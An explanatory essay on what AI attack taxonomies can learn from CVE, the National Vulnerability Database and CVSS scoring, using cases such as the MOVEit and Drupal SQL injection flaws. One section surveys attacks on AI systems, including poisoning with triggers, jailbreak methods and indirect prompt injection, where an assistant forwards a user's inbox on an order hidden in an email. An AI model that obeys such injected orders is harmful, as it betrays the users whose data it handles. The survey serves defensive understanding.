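# What AI attack taxonomies can learn from the successes and failures of cybersecurity frameworks

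## What attack taxonomies are and what they are for

An attack taxonomy is a shared scheme for naming and sorting the ways people attack computer systems. Security teams, software vendors and governments use these schemes to exchange warnings, compare products and decide what to repair. The term loosely covers lists of names, scoring formulas and rankings as well as strict classifications. Conventional computer security has relied on a shared list of flaws since 1999, and in the 2020s several organisations built counterparts for AI systems, mostly modelled on the older schemes.

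The original need was for a way to tell when different security tools were describing the same flaw. In the late 1990s MITRE, a non-profit company that gives technical support to the US government, was trying to combine the output of several such tools on its own network. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) gives the example of a flaw from 1991 that let outsiders into file systems shared over a network (NFS) if they could guess an internal reference to a file. One vendor's database called this flaw "nfs-guess", a competing scanner called it "NFS file handle guessing check", and a public advisory grouped it with other flaws under the name of the patches. Only someone who read all three descriptions could establish that they referred to the same flaw. Nobody could tell how many NFS flaws there were either, because the scanner had 13 tests for NFS problems,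 each of which pointed to the same six advisories, while two other databases returned 20 entries and 4.

Without common names, every pair of databases needs its own translation table. Ten databases need 45 tables, but only ten if each database refers to one common list. Inconsistent names also delayed repairs. According to Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000), another flaw of the period had ten names in vendors' databases, and administrators could not apply a fix if they were unsure which problem it addressed.

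### One flaw, five labels

A more recent flaw shows what the different kinds of framework do. In late May 2023 the Cl0p ransomware gang began stealing data through MOVEit Transfer, a program organisations use to send files. The flaw allowed SQL injection. Programs use SQL to send commands to databases, and if a web application inserts a visitor's input into such a command without neutralising the special characters, the database may execute part of the input as a command. According to *#StopRansomware* (2023), a joint advisory by the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Cl0p used the flaw to install a hidden control program on the server and then took data from the database behind it.

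Four terms need to be kept apart: weakness, vulnerability, attack and incident. A weakness is a general type of flaw, such as SQL injection. A vulnerability is a specific flaw in a specific system that an attacker can exploit, such as the hole in MOVEit. *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) gives definitions of the other two that still work. It defines an attack as a series of steps that an attacker takes to achieve an unauthorised result, and an incident as a group of attacks that belong together because of who carried them out, why, where and when. Under these definitions, Cl0p's break-in at one company was an attack, and the whole campaign was an incident. Usage varies, however. *Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) defines a security incident as anything that actually or potentially endangers a system's confidentiality, integrity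 or availability, which includes a single break-in.

The simplest kind of framework is a list of names for individual flaws. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, for example, gave the MOVEit flaw the number CVE-2023-34362. The number doesn't describe the flaw, but readers can use it to find records that do. NVD's *CVE-2023-34362*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes the flaw and names the five releases that fixed it.

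Classifying a flaw by kind requires a catalogue of weakness types. The vulnerability database GCVE files the MOVEit flaw under CWE-89, the entry for SQL injection in the Common Weakness Enumeration. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page links 28,436 records to that entry, although some flaws may appear there twice. The label matters to people who write programming tools and want to prevent more flaws of the same kind, but it is of little use to an administrator with a server to patch.

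A severity score measures how bad a vulnerability is. Tenable's *CVE-2023-34362* (2023) gives one vulnerability 9.8 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), because an attacker could exploit it over the network, with little effort, without a password and without a victim's help, and could do serious damage. Those inputs don't include the likelihood that someone will try.

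Ranked lists help defenders decide what to address first. The best known, the OWASP Top 10, ranks broad categories of risk to web applications, such as injection. CISA's list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities does a similar job for individual flaws, but doesn't rank them. CISA added the MOVEit flaw on 2 June 2023 and set a deadline of 23 June for applying the update.

The last question is what attackers do, and the FBI and CISA answered it with T1190, a label from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour. MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* defines this technique as using a bug, a temporary glitch or a misconfiguration in an internet-facing system to get into a network. The label is useful because it covers much more than the one flaw. The same gang had gone after file-transfer products from Accellion in 2020 and 2021 and from Fortra in early 2023, also through flaws that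 nobody had yet patched. Tracking behaviour would have shown defenders that this group breaks into file-transfer servers, a pattern they would have missed by tracking only CVE numbers, which were new each time.

These labels are poor substitutes for one another. Teams that use a severity score to order their work, or a list of behaviours to decide what to buy, are using a framework for a purpose its builders did not design it for.

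### What makes a classification good

In the 1990s, the security researchers Howard and Longstaff took six criteria for a good classification from a 1994 textbook by Amoroso. Categories should be mutually exclusive, so that each case fits only one, and exhaustive, so that every case fits somewhere. They should be repeatable, so that different people classify the same case the same way. They should also be unambiguous, accepted and useful.

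Most earlier schemes failed to meet these criteria. A popular list of 24 attack terms had separate entries for viruses and logic bombs, though a virus can contain a logic bomb. Howard and Longstaff had the same difficulty with their own list of attackers' tools, since a toolkit contains scripts. They settled it by stipulating that an attack be filed under the most sophisticated tool involved. They conceded that any taxonomy is an approximation and will fall short in some respects.

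Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) had already gone further in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*. In their view, a taxonomy "implicitly embodies a theory" of the things it sorts, so the right categories depend on what one wants to find out. They classified each of 50 real flaws in three ways, by how it entered the system, when it entered, and where it was located. They promised exclusive and exhaustive categories only "where feasible". Whether something counts as a flaw can also depend on the setting. Letting users install their own programs is a flaw in an air traffic control system but a normal feature of a home computer.

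Frameworks in use deliberately drop some of the criteria. Exclusive categories prevent double counting, so Europol's *Common Taxonomy for Law Enforcement and CSIRTs*, which is meant to yield statistics, keeps them. But they make incidents harder to describe. Cl0p broke in, installed a control program and stole data, and a scheme with room for only one of these would leave out the other two. Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy*, a scheme for incident response teams, states that it is "not an exclusive taxonomy". A top-ten list gives up exhaustiveness so that people will read it.

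Mann and Christey wanted a bare list, with no classification. They defended this with an example from the history of chemistry. Lavoisier and his colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev arranged the elements in his table. On this view, names come first because people can agree on them sooner than on a classification. The argument seems right for a field that needed its tools to work together right away, but a bare list shows no pattern among its entries.

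Repeatability is harder to give up, at least where people act on the result. In May 2026 the makers of Drupal, a widely used system for running websites, fixed an SQL injection flaw that attackers were exploiting within two days. The Hacker News (2026) reported a CVSS score of 6.5, which is medium severity. OSV's *CVE-2026-9082* (2026) gives 9.8, which is critical, and Drupal (2026) rated the flaw 20 out of 25 on its own scale. The gap may come from a later revision or from a disagreement, but a team that patches in order of score would have given the flaw a very different priority depending on which score it used.

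### Coordination benefit and ossification

The case for any of these frameworks rests on its coordination benefit, meaning what separate parties can do because they share the framework and could not do before. A framework that only supplies new words for old activities would not have this benefit. Checking for it requires naming the parties and the task, and finding out how the task went without the framework. Common names for flaws do have this benefit. Mann and Christey wanted to know which scanner recognised the most flaws, but could not find out without laborious matching by hand. Once vendors cite the same identifiers, a buyer can compare their lists by machine. Vendors can also keep their own names. Packagist's *PKSA-h76q-q9b2-4kdc Security Advisory* lists the Drupal flaw under three identifiers, and the CVE number connects them to other organisations' records.

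Ossification occurs when a category, score or practice stays in use despite later evidence against it, because tools, contracts or rules depend on it. One sign is a long lag before new attacks get an entry, measured from the first public demonstration to the date of the entry. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* opens with a complaint that the only suitable classifications were "sadly out-of-date" and missed flaws in modern software. Lag proves little by itself, since a small staff may be slow or may be waiting for evidence of real attacks.

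The evidence is much stronger when maintainers think a boundary is wrong but keep it because a regulation or contract cites it. Zoologists, by contrast, have revised their boundaries. Mann and Christey point out that the grizzly, the Kodiak bear, the brown bear and the California golden bear once counted as separate species and now count as one. The other sign appears among a framework's users, when the number of labels becomes a target. For example, a vendor might advertise that its product covers 90% of a catalogue's entries, and that figure might climb each year while the product catches no more real intruders.

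Dependence on a single maintainer is a separate failure. Even a fully up-to-date catalogue can fail its users when the one office that maintains it runs short of money or staff. NVD's *CVE-2023-36934*, the record of another MOVEit flaw, carried a notice of "temporary delays in enrichment efforts" because the analysts who add scores and product details to bare CVE records had fallen behind. More staff or a second supplier might have reduced that backlog, but better categories would not have.

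### The main attacks on AI systems

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained model to make it give a wrong output. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. Attackers have used evasion to get past AI-based malware detectors. How much an evasion matters depends on what the model is used for. Bieringer and colleagues observe that confusing red with green is far more serious in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout that recognises apples.

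Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data or its labels so that the model learns the fault. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general, or to change its behaviour only when a chosen trigger pattern appears. Poisoning is difficult to prove afterwards because ordinary low-quality data can cause similar symptoms, and finding a malicious sample in the data does not establish that it shaped the model.

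Model extraction, or model stealing, is copying a model without its owner's consent. The attacker sends the model many queries and trains a second model on the answers. An attacker who copies the model's file from a server gets much the same result, and according to Bieringer and colleagues, practitioners tend not to distinguish the two attacks. But they require different defences, because file permissions prevent someone from copying the file but not from querying the model.

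A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Successful jailbreaks have used role-play, invented emergencies, and strings of apparent gibberish found by automated search.

Prompt injection is input that makes a language model act against the intentions of the application's developer. In direct injection, the attacker types the input, for instance telling a shop's chatbot to ignore its rules and reveal its confidential instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker hides the text in a web page, e-mail or document that the model processes while working for someone else. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise an inbox, and the assistant follows an order in one message to forward the rest to a stranger. The danger grows with agents, which are AI systems that take actions through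 tools. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, and authors disagree on how to separate them. One workable rule is that a jailbreak defeats limits set by the model's developer, while an injection defeats those set by the application's developer.

### Why these attacks differ from a bug with a patch

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, and in both, text that should be treated as data works as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that nothing in the data can become a command. Drupal has a layer of code for this purpose. The 2026 flaw was a mistake in that layer, and an update corrected it. A language model, however, receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Developers can train it to tell them apart, but training, unlike the database, does not guarantee that data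 will never work as a command.

Howard and Longstaff used the term "design vulnerability" for a flaw that remains even if programmers implement the design perfectly. An implementation vulnerability comes from a mistake in carrying out a sound design. The MOVEit hole was an implementation vulnerability, but many of the weaknesses attackers exploit in AI models look like design vulnerabilities.

Bieringer and colleagues argue that an evasion attack may work on any model that takes inputs, so the weakness belongs more to the technology than to a particular product. There can be dozens or hundreds of ways to compute a harmful input, and an attacker can try again with each query. Defences for large models are hard even to evaluate. Normally, whoever finds a flaw keeps it private for an agreed period while the vendor prepares a fix, but this makes less sense if no fix is coming. They propose that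 organisations share harmful inputs in batches, and that reports focus on which known weaknesses attackers are exploiting, since nearly every model has known weaknesses.

These points don't fully support their conclusion that applying the existing methods to AI is "doomed to fail". AI systems also contain ordinary software with ordinary bugs, and CVE has entries for flaws in machine-learning libraries such as TensorFlow. Conventional systems also had some flaws that, according to Landwehr and colleagues, nobody could repair because the system's operation depended on them. Such flaws were rare enough in operating systems, however, that the old frameworks could treat them as exceptions.

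## Shared names for software vulnerabilities (CVE and the National Vulnerability Database)

CVE is the most minimal of the widely used frameworks. Researchers had been classifying software flaws for more than twenty years when Mann and Christey proposed CVE in January 1999.

### Why a list of names

In the mid-1970s, two American research projects tried to classify the security flaws of operating systems. RISOS, at Lawrence Livermore Laboratories, defined seven categories and sorted 17 real flaws into them. Protection Analysis, at the University of Southern California, recorded more than 100 errors from six operating systems, hoping to find patterns that a program could search for. The method proved hard to automate, and researchers turned to building systems that would be free of such errors from the start. Protection Analysis never published its collection, which no longer existed by the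 time Landwehr and colleagues reviewed the field in 1994. Their own collection was public, but it was small and fairly old, and they warned readers not to generalise from it.

The categories had also drawn criticism. Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, showed that an analyst could classify two example flaws in several ways under each of three schemes: RISOS, Protection Analysis and a newer one by Aslam. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* is more favorable to the early work and notes that most of the old categories reappear in modern schemes. The list of actual flaws, however, disappeared, although it would have been useful under any theory.

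Mann and Christey doubted that the field would soon agree on categories, because people who deal with flaws look at them for different purposes. Makers of intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic, need to know what an attack looks like in transit. Makers of scanners, which check machines for known flaws, need a way to test for each one. Programmers want to know what mistake caused the flaw, and a company wants to know whether it matters under its own security policy. A database built around one of these purposes works badly for people with the others. For example, a database that defines vulnerabilities as software faults has no good place for a sound program that somebody has configured badly.

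The two had already run into this when they tried to record which operating systems each flaw affected. They considered listing every version with every combination of patches, but nobody had reliable information at that level, and getting it would have taken an overwhelming amount of testing. The other extreme was a choice of four: Unix, Microsoft, Macintosh and Other. They eventually gave up on precision. They reasoned that if people couldn't agree on how to record even something as simple as operating systems, a shared list should require as little agreement as possible. It needed only a unique name for each flaw and enough description to tell it from the rest. Toolmakers could keep everything else in their own databases, in whatever form suited them.

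Mann and Christey admitted that translating between two databases through a common list loses detail, because entries rarely correspond one to one. For example, a single public advisory might cover several flaws that the list names separately. Some of the most complete databases of the time were under copyright, so the new list had to be free for anyone to copy. They also expected that a "single neutral authority" might have to settle disputes. MITRE took on the job, with money from the US government.

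*The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey et al., 1999) describes how MITRE compiled a draft of 663 entries from sources including scanners, an intrusion detection system and a hackers' website. A board of vendors, academics and other specialists then began voting on the entries. The word "vulnerability" caused trouble because some companies would regard a running service that gives away information about its users as a serious breach of policy, while others leave it on deliberately. The board called such a state an "exposure", which is the E in CVE. Default passwords were also a problem, because there were dozens or hundreds of them and giving each its own entry would have made the list harder to maintain and search.

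The draft let MITRE answer its original question of how much each scanner could recognise. One security tool covered 30% of the entries and another 41%.

MITRE released the list in September 1999, and according to Route Fifty, security companies immediately announced compatible products. Some vendors were less enthusiastic. Doty (1999), in *RE*, a message to a mailing list for firewall specialists, quoted Marcus Ranum, who made intrusion detection software. Ranum thought CVE was a good start, but said his team probably wouldn't convert its alerts without huge demand, since it would first have to get more than 500 of them onto the list. Doty, who worked for a scanner vendor, complained that CVE left out operating systems and gave users no way to browse. Aylward (1999), in *RE*, another reply in the same discussion, repeated the complaint. Users couldn't look up, say, all the high-risk flaws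 in file-transfer services that might affect the Solaris operating system.

### From a researcher to a stranger's scanner

Suppose a researcher in Helsinki finds a flaw in a backup program that a hospital in Ohio runs. The researcher and the hospital have never been in contact, and the hospital will never learn who found the flaw.

A researcher who finds a vulnerability reports it to the company that makes the program. If that company is a CVE Numbering Authority, it can issue an identifier itself. There are hundreds of these authorities (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). Many are software vendors, national bodies or platforms that pay researchers for reports. The company first reserves an identifier, and the record has no public details at this stage (NIST, *Vulnerability Status*). The researcher and the company can still use the identifier to discuss the vulnerability while the company writes a patch.

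When the patch is ready, the company fills in the record and publishes it. If the record turns out to be a duplicate, the CVE programme marks it "Rejected" but leaves it on the list, so anyone who sees the number elsewhere knows to ignore it.

The record then goes to the NVD, which belongs to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NVD takes in a new record within about an hour, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026). NIST's analysts then enrich the record by adding a severity score, a weakness type and a machine-readable statement of which products and versions have the flaw. The statement uses a standard set of product names, the Common Platform Enumeration (CPE).

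The hospital's scanner compares its inventory of installed software with the product statement, finds an affected version of the backup program, and raises an alert with the CVE number. An administrator searches for the number, finds the maker's bulletin, and installs the update. Some scanner vendors write a dedicated test for a flaw and don't need the product statement, but their alerts can use the same number.

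Much of this depends only on the CVE number and works even if nobody has classified the flaw. If two scanners report the same number, they have found the same flaw, and the hospital counts it once. CISA can publish its list of exploited flaws by number, and any company can check the list against its own alerts.

Automatically matching vulnerabilities to the inventory requires the statement of which products are affected. Sorting alerts by urgency requires a score or some other sign of risk, and finding out whether SQL injection is becoming rarer requires weakness types. If enrichment stops, the administrator can still look up any CVE number they are given, but the scanner may never report one.

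### The backlog of 2024

In February 2024 NIST's analysts began to fall behind, and many new records went without the details that companies use to decide what to fix. NIST's notices page for the database, *National Vulnerability Database*, attributed the delay to a growing volume of software and "a change in interagency support". CyberScoop's *Behind the struggle for control of the CVE program* (2025) reported that the funding had run out.

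On 29 May NIST announced that it had hired a contractor and expected to clear the backlog by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. It missed that date. By November a full team was handling new records as they arrived and had dealt with every backlogged flaw on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. NIST conceded that its estimate had been "optimistic", because outside organisations had supplied data on the backlogged flaws in a format that its systems couldn't import efficiently.

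Formats had also caused trouble in May 2024. The CVE programme introduced a new version of its record format on 8 May, and NIST could not process records in that version until 14 May. Because one organisation names vulnerabilities and the other enriches the records, they don't have to agree on much, but they do need a common record format.

### The contract scare of April 2025

In mid-April 2025, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum warned the CVE board in a letter that the government contract to run the CVE programme would expire on 16 April. The contract had been worth about $40 million the year before. Barsoum expected a break in service to harm national vulnerability databases, toolmakers and incident response teams, among others. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity that existing entries would stay online but that it would add no new ones.

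On the day of the deadline, the board announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to take over the work. In the press release, it cited long-standing concerns about tying a resource relied on worldwide to "a single government sponsor". That afternoon MITRE said it had found money to continue, and the programme got an 11-month extension.

CISA, which pays for the programme, disputed the usual account. Matt Hartman, then its acting head of cybersecurity, said in a statement that there had been no funding issue, only a contract administration problem that the parties had resolved before the contract lapsed. He may well be right about the money, but it is still worrying that an administrative problem could bring the worldwide naming of vulnerabilities within a day of stopping. Several people also told KrebsOnSecurity that the programme's budget had been left to the last minute before.

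The scare drew attention to alternatives. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the European Union Vulnerability Database. CIRCL, a computer incident response centre in Luxembourg, developed GCVE, a separate system for allocating identifiers. In October 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposed a Global Vulnerability Catalog that would start from CVE and draw money from several governments, industry and philanthropy. CISA published its own plans to bring in more international participants and look at other sources of funding.

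Pete Allor, the CVE Foundation's treasurer, told CyberScoop that moving the programme would be fairly easy because "CVE is just a namespace". Ben Edwards, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, also thought others could take it over, since most of the infrastructure is open. They have a point, because an organisation can inherit a list of numbers and descriptions without also inheriting a theory to defend or a large staff of classifiers.

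Nick Leiserson, a lead author of the think tank's proposal, said that a catalogue loses almost all its usefulness once it fragments, and that governments were the most likely cause. If Europe, the United States and a foundation each gave the same flaw a different number, someone would have to maintain translation tables between them, which is work that CVE was meant to end. The alternatives are therefore most useful as replacements if CVE ends, or as databases that add information under the existing numbers.

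*CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) reported in March 2026 that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and removed the looming expiry date. According to Brumfield's sources, the programme appeared to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. The board had heard in January that funding would last well beyond March. But even board members could not see the terms, according to a summary of the article on daily.dev, a site for software developers, so outsiders can't tell how long the protection lasts or what would end it. The programme also still has only one sponsor, which was the foundation's original complaint.

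### NIST stops enriching every record

On 15 April 2026, NIST gave up its aim of analysing every CVE record. Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not keep pace with submissions. In the first three months of 2026, submissions were nearly a third higher than in the same period of 2025 (NIST, 2026). Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference on the day of the announcement that "our ability to keep up is just not there".

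NIST now gives priority to three groups of flaws, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists:

- flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software", as a 2021 executive order defines it

Every other flaw still gets a page in the database, with the status "Not Scheduled". NIST also gave that status to the whole unenriched backlog from before 1 March 2026 and stopped trying to clear it. Analysts no longer routinely add their own severity score if the numbering authority has supplied one. They reanalyse an altered record only if they know of a change that materially affects their earlier work.

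When a vulnerability is marked "Not Scheduled", a scanner receives its number and description but not NIST's statement of which products are affected. A scanner that relies on that statement has nothing to compare with its inventory, so it raises no alert. The hospital in Ohio would see the same clean report whether its backup program was safe or had a vulnerability that NIST hadn't processed. The scanner could still detect the vulnerability if the program's maker had put usable product data in the original record, or if the scanner's vendor had written its own test. Large vendors can afford this work, but a small company or volunteer project may not be able to, and its software is also less likely to meet the second or third criterion.

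NIST acknowledged that the criteria may miss some serious flaws, and it invites users to request enrichment by e-mail. This helps users who already know that a particular record matters to them, but enrichment was largely meant to help them find that out. The criteria also follow the American government's priorities. That is reasonable for an agency funded by American taxpayers, but organizations in other countries, such as a hospital in Portugal, have no say in which software counts as critical.

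### A hundred thousand records in a year

The change came just before a much larger surge. In February 2026, FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, predicted 59,427 new CVE records for the year. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) reported that it increased the figure to about 66,000 in June. By 13 November the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Even if NIST had kept trying to enrich every CVE, a full year at its record 2025 pace would have covered less than half of those counted by mid-November.

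Most of the increase seems to come from people using AI to search code for flaws. In *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to this. Anthropic's Glasswing programme, which gave selected organisations an AI model with unusual hacking ability so that they could secure their software, directly accounts for very little of the increase. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 records by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. The rest of the AI-assisted finds come from many researchers and companies using their own tools. FIRST's forecasters also attributed the rise to changes in how people find and report flaws, and saw no sign that software in general was getting worse.

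VulnCheck put the share of flaws that attackers exploit at about 1.4% and said that it had stayed stable, so when the total number of flaws doubles, the number exploited doubles too. Google's threat researchers, who use a much narrower count, also found an increase, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. They suspect that attackers are using AI to study patches and announcements and work out how to exploit flaws that vendors have already fixed. If they are right, attackers can start working on an exploit as soon as a patch or announcement is published, and a company whose scanner is waiting for a product statement has less time to install the patch before they finish.

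AI has also produced records of flaws that don't exist. In August 2026 the software company JFrog examined 55 CVE records from a single code repository and concluded that AI had invented 54 of them. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that they still reached the NVD. In 1999 the board voted on each entry before it became official. Baker and colleagues worried that voting would cause delays, so they gave new flaws provisional numbers that people could use to discuss them before the vote. Hundreds of numbering authorities can now publish without a vote, and the list could not grow by 100,000 entries in a year if each one needed one. NIST analysts were supposed to examine each record after it was published, but they no longer examine most of them.

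NIST hopes that automation will help. In August 2026 it published 30 questions about how to rebuild the database for what it called a "continuous, contextual, and automated" system, with replies due by 13 October. In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded by proposing four structural changes to the whole CVE system, which suggests that they think the problem extends beyond NIST.

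### Did CVE last because it classified so little?

Baker and colleagues, who were among CVE's founders, named its narrow scope as one of the main reasons the project kept moving, because leaving out categories avoided many arguments among participants. The later record mostly supports them. A CVE number from 1999 still refers to the same flaw, even if theories of why flaws occur have changed since. Classification could be added later, outside CVE. *The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration*, MITRE's proposal for a catalogue of weakness types, aimed to build on the acceptance that CVE had already won. And when enrichment faltered in 2024, numbering authorities kept issuing CVE numbers.

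CVE may have survived for reasons other than its minimal design. RISOS and Protection Analysis were temporary research projects, while CVE had a permanent host, government funding, free distribution, and a board that included the vendors who would have to adopt it. A scheme with seven categories might have lasted as well with the same advantages, so it's hard to say how much the minimal design contributed.

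A more serious objection is that the list alone was never enough for users. Baker and colleagues wrote that the lack of categories "drastically reduces the direct utility of the enumeration", and that administrators would depend on fuller databases to understand and patch a flaw. Within weeks of the release, Doty asked for information on operating systems and a way to sort entries. The NVD eventually provided much of this, and companies built their routines around it. When the NVD fell behind, companies still had the names but couldn't tell which of their machines were at risk.

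Mann and Christey could not find a practical way to record which operating systems a flaw affected, so they left that to each database. The product statement records this information for every kind of software, and writing one for each record was part of the work that overwhelmed NIST. Booth said in 2026 that the number of standard product names was also growing, largely because of AI tools that find flaws. Leaving this information out of CVE let the list start in 1999, but somebody still had to record it, and for years most users relied on one office to provide it free of charge.

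So the claim holds for the names but not for the system people use. CVE entries contain little, which made them easy to agree on and probably easy to hand over, but the classification that made the names useful still needed funding. More than one organisation can at least supply that classification. Since July 2024 the NVD has displayed CISA's severity scores and weakness types beside its own and attributed each to its source. The authorities that assign CVE numbers can supply theirs too. Two organisations can disagree about a flaw's score and still be clear about which flaw they mean, as long as they use the same CVE number.

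## Severity scores for vulnerabilities (CVSS)

A CVE number identifies a flaw, and a CVSS score rates its severity. An advisory council to the US government published the first version of CVSS in 2005, and FIRST, the association of incident response teams, has maintained it since. Version 3.1 dates from 2019.

### How a base score is built

FIRST sorts the inputs, which it calls metrics, into three groups. Base metrics describe the features of a vulnerability that stay the same over time and for every user. Temporal metrics cover features that change over time, such as whether working attack code is available. Environmental metrics cover what is particular to one organisation, such as how much it depends on the affected machine. Only the base metrics are required, and published scores are nearly always base scores.

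An analyst produces a CVSS score by making eight judgements. Seven of them carry a weight, and the eighth, scope, determines which version of the formula applies.

| Metric | What the analyst decides | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
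| Privileges required | What kind of account the attacker needs first | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (0.68 and 0.50 for low and high if scope changes) |
| User interaction | Whether a victim has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage reaches beyond the vulnerable component | No weight |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | How far the attacker can read data, alter data and interrupt service | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 (for each of the three) |

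NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets out the formula, which has one part for damage and one for ease of attack. If scope doesn't change, the steps are:

- Combined damage = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)
- Impact = 6.42 × combined damage
- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
- Base score = impact + exploitability, with a ceiling of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

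A flaw with no impact scores 0. If scope changes, impact has a more complicated formula and the sum is multiplied by 1.08.

The MOVEit flaw gets the highest weight on every metric. Combined damage is 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.915, so impact is 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. These add up to 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.

A second analyst might judge that the attacker could read and alter only some of the data and could not interrupt the service. Combined damage would then fall to 0.39 and the total to 6.401, which rounds up to 6.5. The standard labels scores critical from 9.0, high from 7.0 and medium from 4.0, so these three changed judgements would move the flaw from critical to medium. The same two scores, 9.8 and 6.5, circulated for the Drupal flaw of May 2026.

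### One number, and the rules that cite it

CVSS gives software makers, scanner companies and their customers a common scale, so they don't have to negotiate one. A software maker publishes a score, another company's scanner sorts its alerts by that score, and a manager who could not follow the technical advisory can see which item is near the top. Each score comes with a short string of letters that records the analyst's answers, so anyone can recalculate it.

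A shared numeric score is also convenient for writing rules. The payment card industry requires businesses that handle card data to have an approved company scan their internet-facing systems at least once every three months. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Approved Scanning Vendors Program Guide* (2010) required those companies to fail almost any system with a flaw that scored 4.0 or higher. The stated purpose was consistency between scanning companies. Merchants could choose among many of them, and the card brands, which can fine businesses that don't comply, needed a pass to mean the same thing whichever company did the scan.

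The council already knew that the score did not quite measure what it cared about. Under the 2010 guide, regardless of score, SQL injection flaws caused an automatic failure, and flaws that let attackers interrupt a service but not read or alter data could not cause one. A scanning company could also depart from the NVD's score if it documented its reasons.

The PCI Security Standards Council still uses the threshold. Its merchant guidance, *Can entities be PCI DSS compliant if they have performed vulnerability scans*, defines a passing external scan as one with no flaw scored 4.0 or above. The 2010 guide used CVSS version 2.0, but the scoring formula has changed since then. According to Praetorian's *PCI ASV CVSS Scoring Engine and Pass/Fail Gate*, the documentation for one scanning product, the scanner now uses a flaw's version 3.1 score if it has one, then 3.0, then 2.0. Two flaws in the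 same report can therefore be held to the same threshold even though their scores were calculated with different formulas.

### Severity is not risk

Risk depends on how likely an attack is and how much it would harm a particular organisation, and a CVSS base score measures neither. Young's *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, a set of slides from the PCI Security Standards Council, illustrates this with a worn tyre, which is dangerous on a moving car but much less so as a spare in the garage.

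CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a 2021 order to federal agencies, reported that attackers had publicly exploited less than 4% of CVEs. Many flaws with critical scores were so complex that nobody had seen an attack on them outside a laboratory. Attackers also use flaws with low scores, often combining one that gives them a foothold with another that lets them extend their control. A team that fixes flaws in order of score, starting with the 10s, may take a long time to reach either one.

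### The case against the formula

Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2021), in *Time to Change the CVSS?*, argued that the formula had no adequate justification. The analyst's answers are ordered labels. High damage is worse than low damage, but the labels give no reason to count it about two and a half times as much (0.56 against 0.22). The formula also adds damage to ease of attack, which is odd because risk analysts normally multiply the size of a loss by its probability. Under version 3.1, a flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit, but that leaks only a little data, scores 5.3. Nearly four of those points are for ease of attack, and the total is enough to fail a payment card scan.

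To set the constants, FIRST's working group took real vulnerabilities, decided which combinations of answers should be rated low, medium, high or critical, and then adjusted the formula until it matched those ratings, with help from the consultancy Deloitte & Touche. The formula therefore summarises expert opinion, and it can be tested against that opinion. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring et al., NIST, 2022) compared the equation's results with the judgement of the standard's own maintainers, because the equation had features that were "both non-intuitive and unjustified". The match was close, with an average difference of a little over a tenth of a point.

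Spring thus co-wrote both the criticism and the test that partly answered it. The result shows that the formula is not arbitrary, at least as a record of its maintainers' opinions, but it does not show that those opinions track real harm. NIST was still asking the public for data that could serve as ground truth.

*CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* goes further and claims that scores have no correlation with exploitation in the wild, which looks too strong. In figures from 2023, flaws that scored 7 or more made up 58.1% of all published CVEs but 82.1% of the exploited ones. If scores had no relation to exploitation, the two percentages would be about the same. The score therefore carries some information about what attackers will use, but not much.

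### Scorers disagree, even with themselves

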